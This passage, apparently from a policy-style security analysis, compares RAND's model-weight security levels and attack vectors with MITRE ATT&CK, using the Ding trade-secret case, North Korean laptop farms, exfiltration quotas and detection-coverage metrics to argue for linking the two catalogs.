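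The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the material as more than 2,000 pages on Google's AI chips, the systems built from them, the software that coordinates thousands of chips, and a custom network card. It does not mention model weights. Ding took know-how, which is closer to what the Insights catalog covers than to what the first RAND report covers.

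The title of that announcement is now out of date. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand. He found there was not enough evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

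On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and in October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*). Ding is also appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

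The rulings affect which entry fits the case. RAND's nearest vector is bribes and cooperation, which involves someone acting on behalf of an adversary. The head of another Chinese company offered Ding a job worth about $14,800 a month. The indictment's first emails about the job are dated June 13, 2022, about three weeks after the first upload, but they refer to an offer already made, so the dates do not show whether it prompted the theft. In an earlier order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself" and Zhisuan. On that account, Ding was an insider working for his own benefit. RAND has an attacker class for such insiders but no clear vector.

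Ding's actions on the network would fall under two ATT&CK techniques, Data from Information Repositories and then Exfiltration to Cloud Storage. ATT&CK would not cover everything else in the case. For example, while Ding was in China in December 2023, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building on three days to make it look as if he was at work.

Google found evidence of the main theft in its own logs, but only after information from outside its network gave it a reason to look. The company recorded file transfers to outside services and had software to detect data loss. It noticed a new upload in early December 2023, but Ding told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. On about December 29, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It then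 searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before.

Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria describing the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The method worked for documents because they are small. At 3,000 characters a page, 2,000 pages of text take up about 6 megabytes. A 2-terabyte model is more than 300,000 times larger, so copying it through a notes program would be impractical. An insider stealing weights would need a drive, a fast connection or an outside accomplice.

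### North Korean workers under false names

North Korea has placed large numbers of IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies, using stolen or invented identities. Accomplices in the United States receive the company laptops and keep them running at home so that the workers seem to be in the country. Investigators call these setups laptop farms. Christina Chapman ran one from her home in Arizona. The Justice Department said she had helped workers get jobs at 309 American companies and that the scheme brought in more than $17 million. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. In November 2025 the department announced five more guilty pleas in schemes that had affected more than 136 companies.

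The workers mostly took wages, which help fund the North Korean government, but some also took data. The FBI warned in January 2025 that workers had copied companies' code to personal accounts and that some had demanded money to keep it private. In June 2025 the Justice Department described a scheme in which an overseas participant accessed files, including export-controlled military technical data, at a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. None of these cases is a known theft of a leading model's weights.

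RAND had listed this route in May 2024 as candidate placement. Its description fits the North Korean scheme in one respect, because the workers could apply to hundreds of companies with much the same qualifications. But RAND calls placement "much more costly (and less opportunistic)" than other recruitment and illustrates it with people like Kim Philby, whereas the North Korean scheme was cheap and opportunistic. A developer that read the entry as a warning about a few carefully trained spies might not have checked whether a new remote engineer was the person on the identity card.

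ATT&CK's Social Engineering technique could loosely cover an applicant who deceives a recruiter, although its examples concern password resets and payments. ATT&CK covers the laptop farms better, with a sub-technique for hardware that lets someone control a computer remotely. The worker then logs in with an account the company issued. The center's knowledge base could record what the worker copies, but the hiring made the theft possible, and it happened before the worker had any access.

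| Step | RAND's lists | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| Ding decides to steal for his own company | No vector; OC3 includes insiders | None |
| Ding copies files he is allowed to read | No separate vector | Data from Information Repositories |
| Ding uploads them to a personal account | None | Exfiltration to Cloud Storage |
| A colleague scans Ding's badge | None | None |
| A North Korean worker gets a job under a false name | Candidate placement | Social Engineering, loosely |
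| An accomplice hosts the worker's laptop | None | Remote Access Hardware, if the accomplice attaches such a device |

### What the 2025 workshop means for weights

In May 2025 RAND held a workshop in San Francisco on protecting research insights. Ten experts attended and ten more took part asynchronously. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that participants consistently stressed human intelligence as the highest-priority threat and rated it highly feasible for every attacker class, including amateurs.

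The participants worked in security engineering and in AI research, safety, hardware and software security. These are mostly technical fields, so the experts were not simply promoting their own specialty, but many may have had little direct experience of recruitment. Each expert answered yes or no to whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers converted the totals to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that most experts thought an attack was feasible, but does not measure how often it succeeds.

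The finding applies only partly to weights. Much of the concern was about employees who accidentally reveal information in casual conversation or a conference talk, and a weight file cannot leak that way. A careless remark might still help someone steal weights by revealing who administers the storage or which employees have emergency access.

Bribery, extortion and placement carry over better, because an employee who can read the weights can copy them or let someone else in. The main difference is how many people an attacker could usefully recruit. Suppose that each person with access has a 1 percent chance per year of passing on what they can reach, independently of the others. With 20 people, the chance of at least one leak in a year is:

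1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

With 200 people it is about 0.87. A developer may be able to give only 20 people full read access to the weights, since most staff just need the model's answers, but it would struggle to do research if only 20 people could discuss a new training method.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing insights into compartments, so that even a planted employee learns only part of what the company knows. Weights are harder to divide because a running model needs all of them. A developer can instead more carefully screen the few people who can read or release the whole file, and require two of them to approve any copy. The screening would also have to cover anyone who can grant that access, such as the help-desk worker who resets an administrator's password.

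## From an entry on a list to a defence

A developer who knows that a thief could bribe an engineer or find a stray checkpoint still has to decide what to protect first and how well. RAND links attacks to protective measures by asking who could carry out each attack. MITRE gives advice on preventing and detecting each technique in ATT&CK.

### How RAND places a measure

RAND starts from its five-point feasibility scores. A measure against a vector belongs at this security level:

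level = the lowest class number whose score is above 1

Suppose a vector scores 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 for OC1 to OC5. OC3 is the lowest class with a score above 1, so the measure against that vector belongs at SL3. Each level includes everything required at the levels below it, so SL4 and SL5 require the measure too.

The rule ignores how far above 1 a score is. A vector that scores 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 would also lead to SL3, although an OC3 attacker would find it much easier. The rule is cautious, because it adds a measure for even a slight chance of success. But it doesn't help a company with a limited budget choose between two SL3 measures.

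The rule also determines only when a company needs protection against a vector, not what protection it needs. RAND collected possible measures from government guidance, security reports, academic papers and its experts. It then adjusted the levels with the experts to account for how measures affect one another and the need for several layers of defense. A reader therefore can't reconstruct every placement from the scores.

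The scores are for a company with only basic security, so they estimate who could succeed before the company adds a measure, not whether the measure would stop them. In the Insights catalog, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues addressed this by also asking experts how well each security level would work. They compared the strength of the attackers with that of the protection, and used the resulting "gap scores" to find levels that were too weak or too strong. This is a better check, but it still relies on opinion rather than tests.

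### How ATT&CK gets from a technique to an alert

MITRE links techniques to mitigations, which are ways to prevent them, and to detection strategies, which are ways to notice them. A detection strategy contains analytics, which describe more specifically what to look for in a system's logs. In version 20, MITRE lists 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics for the Enterprise matrix.

That is about one detection strategy for each technique or sub-technique, with an average of two and a half analytics, but there are only 44 mitigations for all of them. ATT&CK is therefore much more specific about detecting intruders than about keeping them out.

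MITRE also links techniques to the groups that have used them. For example, MITRE's *Volt Typhoon* covers a group that the US government links to China. It lists the group's theft of files from a sensitive file server under Data from Local System, and records that the group saved collected data in password-protected archives. A company worried about Volt Typhoon can look up the group's techniques and check whether it would notice them.

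### One forgotten copy, two defenses

Suppose a researcher copies a checkpoint to a shared server for a weekend experiment and forgets about it. In the RAND catalog, this falls under the vector for additional, less secure copies.

At SL2, RAND wants weights kept only on servers with access control and encryption, never on laptops or as ordinary files that anyone can move. It accepts that researchers may make copies the company doesn't track, but the same rules apply to those copies. The company must either prevent copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for them.

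SL3 is stricter. The company keeps weights in a few centrally managed places, and several people, including a senior executive, have to approve each full copy. RAND would let at most 20 people make copies. Even authorized users work through software that makes the weights hard to extract, or on an isolated network.

One of RAND's options for SL3 lets researchers run any code they like on the weights but limits how much data they can take out. It suggests 1 gigabyte a month for each researcher and a maximum number of accounts, such as 50. It also advises companies to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than their size in memory, because a thief might copy them at lower precision or take only part of the model. For a terabyte model, that means planning for 100 gigabytes:

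- One dishonest researcher would need 100 ÷ 1 = 100 months.
- An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 100 ÷ 50 = 2 months.

The quota works well against one insider but much less well against someone who has taken over the accounts system. Fifty full quotas come to 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of the model. RAND suggests elsewhere in the same option that total output should stay below 1 percent a year, so a developer would need a limit on the total as well as on each account.

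A search may miss a copy that has been compressed or renamed, and it won't find copies on machines it can't scan, such as a customer's server. If the company searches once a week, a stray copy will exist for three and a half days on average before the next search, while a thief with a gigabit connection could take a terabyte in about two hours. Preventing copies avoids that delay, but it is inconvenient for researchers. RAND acknowledges that many workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, need full access to the weights and so don't meet its SL3 rules.

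ATT&CK has no entry for the forgotten copy, so a defender has to start from what the thief would do with it. The nearest techniques are Data from Local System and, if the copy is in the cloud, Data from Cloud Storage. A defender working from these would set alerts for accounts that read files they don't normally use, or far more data than usual. MITRE's mitigations for cloud storage include encryption, stronger login checks and regular reviews of permissions. A review might reveal that too many people can open the file, but not that the file shouldn't be there.

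An alert can reveal the theft of a copy no matter how the copy was made, if the server logs who reads its files and someone collects the logs. Neither may happen on a server the security team has forgotten, so the alert is likely to be missing on the servers that need it most.

Training jobs, tests and customer services read weights all day, so an alert has to distinguish theft from ordinary work. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has studied this problem for techniques that closely resemble legitimate activity. It listed the kinds of data that ATT&CK associates with each technique, found the logs that provide them, and checked which of those logs public detection rules already use. It concluded that choosing a minimum set of logs requires considering their quality as well as whether they can technically show the behavior.

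The two defenses work better together. Once a developer keeps all its weights in a few approved places, any copy found elsewhere is a reason to investigate, so the developer no longer has to judge whether each read of that copy looks normal. The approved places will still have a lot of legitimate traffic, so they will need the more careful alerts.

### What each list leaves a defender without

RAND calls for access logs from SL1 and automatic detection of unusual activity from SL3, but it does not supply the alert rules. ATT&CK users can often find such rules ready-made. MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) counts the rules for each technique in four public collections: MITRE's own, Sigma, Elastic and Splunk. A team can look up Data from Local System in these collections and adapt the rules it finds. It cannot look up RAND's vector for stray copies in the same way, because nobody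 labels detection rules with RAND's vectors.

Reports on real intrusions often list the ATT&CK techniques used, which a security team can compare directly with its own alerts. To use the RAND catalog, someone has to read the incident report and decide which of the catalog's vectors apply.

MITRE also publishes each version of ATT&CK, along with a list of changes, in machine-readable form. A company can then automatically find which of its rules a new version affects. RAND publishes its vectors as tables and text in a report, without identifiers or a regular update schedule.

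ATT&CK offers no guidance on how much protection is enough against a given attacker. For example, MITRE has a single mitigation called Update Software, while RAND shortens the deadline for updates as the attacker becomes more capable.

| Security level | Employees' devices | Production systems |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Two weeks | Up to a month, if updating is difficult or risky |
| SL2 | 7 days | 21 days |
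| SL3 | 2 days, for critical security updates | 7 days, for critical security updates |

The exact numbers are RAND's examples and depend on expert judgment. But a company director can ask whether the company meets them, and a government can ask whether they suit the attackers it expects. Neither can find the answer in ATT&CK's links between techniques and groups, since a state team and a teenager may use the same technique. ATT&CK also lacks mitigations for most of the physical and human routes, because it has no techniques for those routes.

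### Why counting covered techniques misleads

Many security teams show their ATT&CK coverage as a heatmap, a copy of the matrix with covered techniques in green and the others in red. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, points out that two organizations can both mark the same technique green but differ greatly in their ability to detect it.

An intruder can usually carry out a technique in several ways. Feffer, who leads detection engineering at the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, calls each distinct way an implementation. For instance, an intruder can make Windows run a program at a set time by using PowerShell, editing the registry, typing a command or supplying a task file. A rule that looks for the command may miss the registry edit. If a team's rules detect two of a technique's eight known implementations, the team's implementation coverage is 2 out of 8, even if the heatmap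 shows the technique in green.

The measures can diverge widely. Suppose there are ten techniques, each with eight implementations. Team A has one narrow rule for each technique, while Team B has thorough rules for five of them.

| Measure | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques with at least one rule | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Implementations detected | 10 of 80 | 40 of 80 |

Team A has the better heatmap but detects a quarter as many implementations as Team B.

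Feffer also measures the rules' robustness, which is how hard it is for an intruder to avoid setting off a rule, and their precision, which is how well a rule separates hostile from harmless activity. For weights, a rule that looks for a file with a certain name would be precise but not robust, because a thief can rename the file. A rule that reports every large read would be robust, at least against a thief in a hurry, but every training job would set it off.

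The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* summarize two case studies of this approach, one of 144 public rules for Windows logs and one of Volt Typhoon's behavior. In the Volt Typhoon study, high technique coverage could hide gaps in implementation coverage and rule quality. This matters for frontier developers because they might face state-backed groups like Volt Typhoon.

Implementation coverage has limits too. Feffer's team built its catalog of implementations from ATT&CK and a public collection of attack tests called Atomic Red Team, using a language model to put the material into a common form. The eight in "2 out of 8" are therefore the known implementations, and a capable state may have others. A score of 7 out of 8 also doesn't mean a seven-in-eight chance of catching a thief, because a thief who knows about the gap will use it. The detailed log data cover Windows security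 events and Sysmon, a Microsoft monitoring tool, but AI clusters mostly run Linux, so a developer would have to extend the method before using it on the machines that hold its weights.

The same caution applies to counting RAND's vectors. A company that has dealt only with backups could mark the vector for additional copies as covered. It would learn more by listing the kinds of copies it might have and recording when it last checked for each.

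### Control catalogs and developers' policies

Large organizations often plan their security around a catalog of protective measures, called controls, rather than a list of attacks. One of the best known is SP 800-53, which NIST maintains for US government systems. RAND's levels had some links to NIST's work from the start. Besides the mapping to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, RAND includes the SP 800-171 measures in SL3. These are NIST's requirements for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information.

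*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) makes the connection more direct by presenting RAND's highest level as an overlay on SP 800-53, meaning a version of that catalog adapted to a particular kind of system. The overlay has 43 controls in 10 families and aims for protection against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. The first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff because a developer has to plan these years ahead. For example, a company cannot quickly add shielding or a new supply of trusted hardware after training a dangerous model.

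NIST is writing its own overlays for AI systems, which cover model weights among other components. The project began as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems, and NIST has since changed "Securing AI" to "Super Intelligence" in the name. An early outline (NIST, 2026), for AI that makes predictions rather than generating text, assumes a system of "moderate impact" and starts from the matching set of SP 800-53 controls. A developer that expects an OC5 operation would need considerably more protection.

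Some AI developers have cited RAND in their policies. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended protection roughly in line with RAND's SL2 for some dangerous capabilities, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, which the company has since replaced, named ATT&CK as a tool for analyzing threats and listed the RAND report and SP 800-53 as guidance to follow where appropriate.

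These citations show that developers find RAND's levels useful for describing a goal, but not that any company has reached any of those levels. RAND says its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a developer can claim to be "aligned" with SL3 without an agreed test of what that means.

### Separate, merged or linked

There is a good case for keeping weight theft on a separate list. General frameworks such as NIST's have increasingly let each organization decide what security it needs. RAND considers this reasonable when a company mostly bears its own losses, but a problem when a theft could harm everyone else, because companies can reach very different conclusions about what is enough. A separate catalog with fixed levels gives outsiders a standard to hold a developer to. It can also cover bribery and armed break-ins, and list attacks before there is any public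 case of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues showed that the approach can be extended to another asset without starting from scratch.

The drawback is that separate lists multiply. Ten days after the Insights catalog came out, RAND published *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky et al., 2026), which lists 31 classes of weakness in generative AI. It is organized by weakness rather than by attack, which suits its subject. But a security team now has three RAND lists to reconcile with one another and with ATT&CK and ATLAS.

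Supporters of a merger would instead add the missing attacks to ATT&CK or ATLAS. Each new entry would then have an identifier, a place in incident reports and a team to maintain it, and thousands of organizations could contribute evidence. *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function* (Sundar, 2026) set out plans for that year to identify data sources, analytics and detections for attacks on AI systems. If that work covers weight-file theft, it would fill one of the larger gaps in ATLAS.

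But most users of ATT&CK have no reason to plan for a military takeover, and entries based on secret testimony would weaken a database that people trust as a record of real attacks. A merger would also leave out RAND's levels unless MITRE began rating how much protection each kind of attacker requires, which would be a major change in ATT&CK's purpose.

MITRE published a separate Fight Fraud Framework instead of putting every fraud technique into ATT&CK, which suggests a compromise for weight theft. Fraudsters combine hacking with older tricks that don't involve computer networks, and Sundar explains that this mix of ATT&CK and traditional techniques made a combined framework necessary. Weight thieves mix methods in much the same way.

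A linked catalog would keep RAND's vectors and levels but cite ATT&CK or ATLAS techniques where they exist. Developers could then use existing work, such as the center's mappings from ATT&CK techniques to SP 800-53 controls and the mapping to the Cloud Security Alliance's controls that it added in January 2026. Someone could start from a RAND vector, look up the matching technique, and find a detection rule and a control that an auditor would recognize.

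The main objection is the upkeep. In February 2026, Sundar planned to update the center's mappings to version 18 of ATT&CK, but MITRE released versions 19 and 20 before the end of October. If an organization devoted to this work can fall behind, a small team at RAND or a developer probably would too. The center hopes to speed up the work with AI. Errors can also build up along the chain, because a technique may match only part of a vector, and a control may stop only some ways of using the technique.

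Even so, linking the lists seems the best of the three options, because it keeps both RAND's levels and MITRE's detections, and the mapping would be fairly small. Only 38 vectors need checking, and the five for human intelligence have almost no counterparts to maintain. Each link should have a note on which part of the vector it covers. For stray copies, the note on the link to Data from Cloud Storage would explain that the technique covers stealing the file, and that finding and removing the copy beforehand is a separate job.
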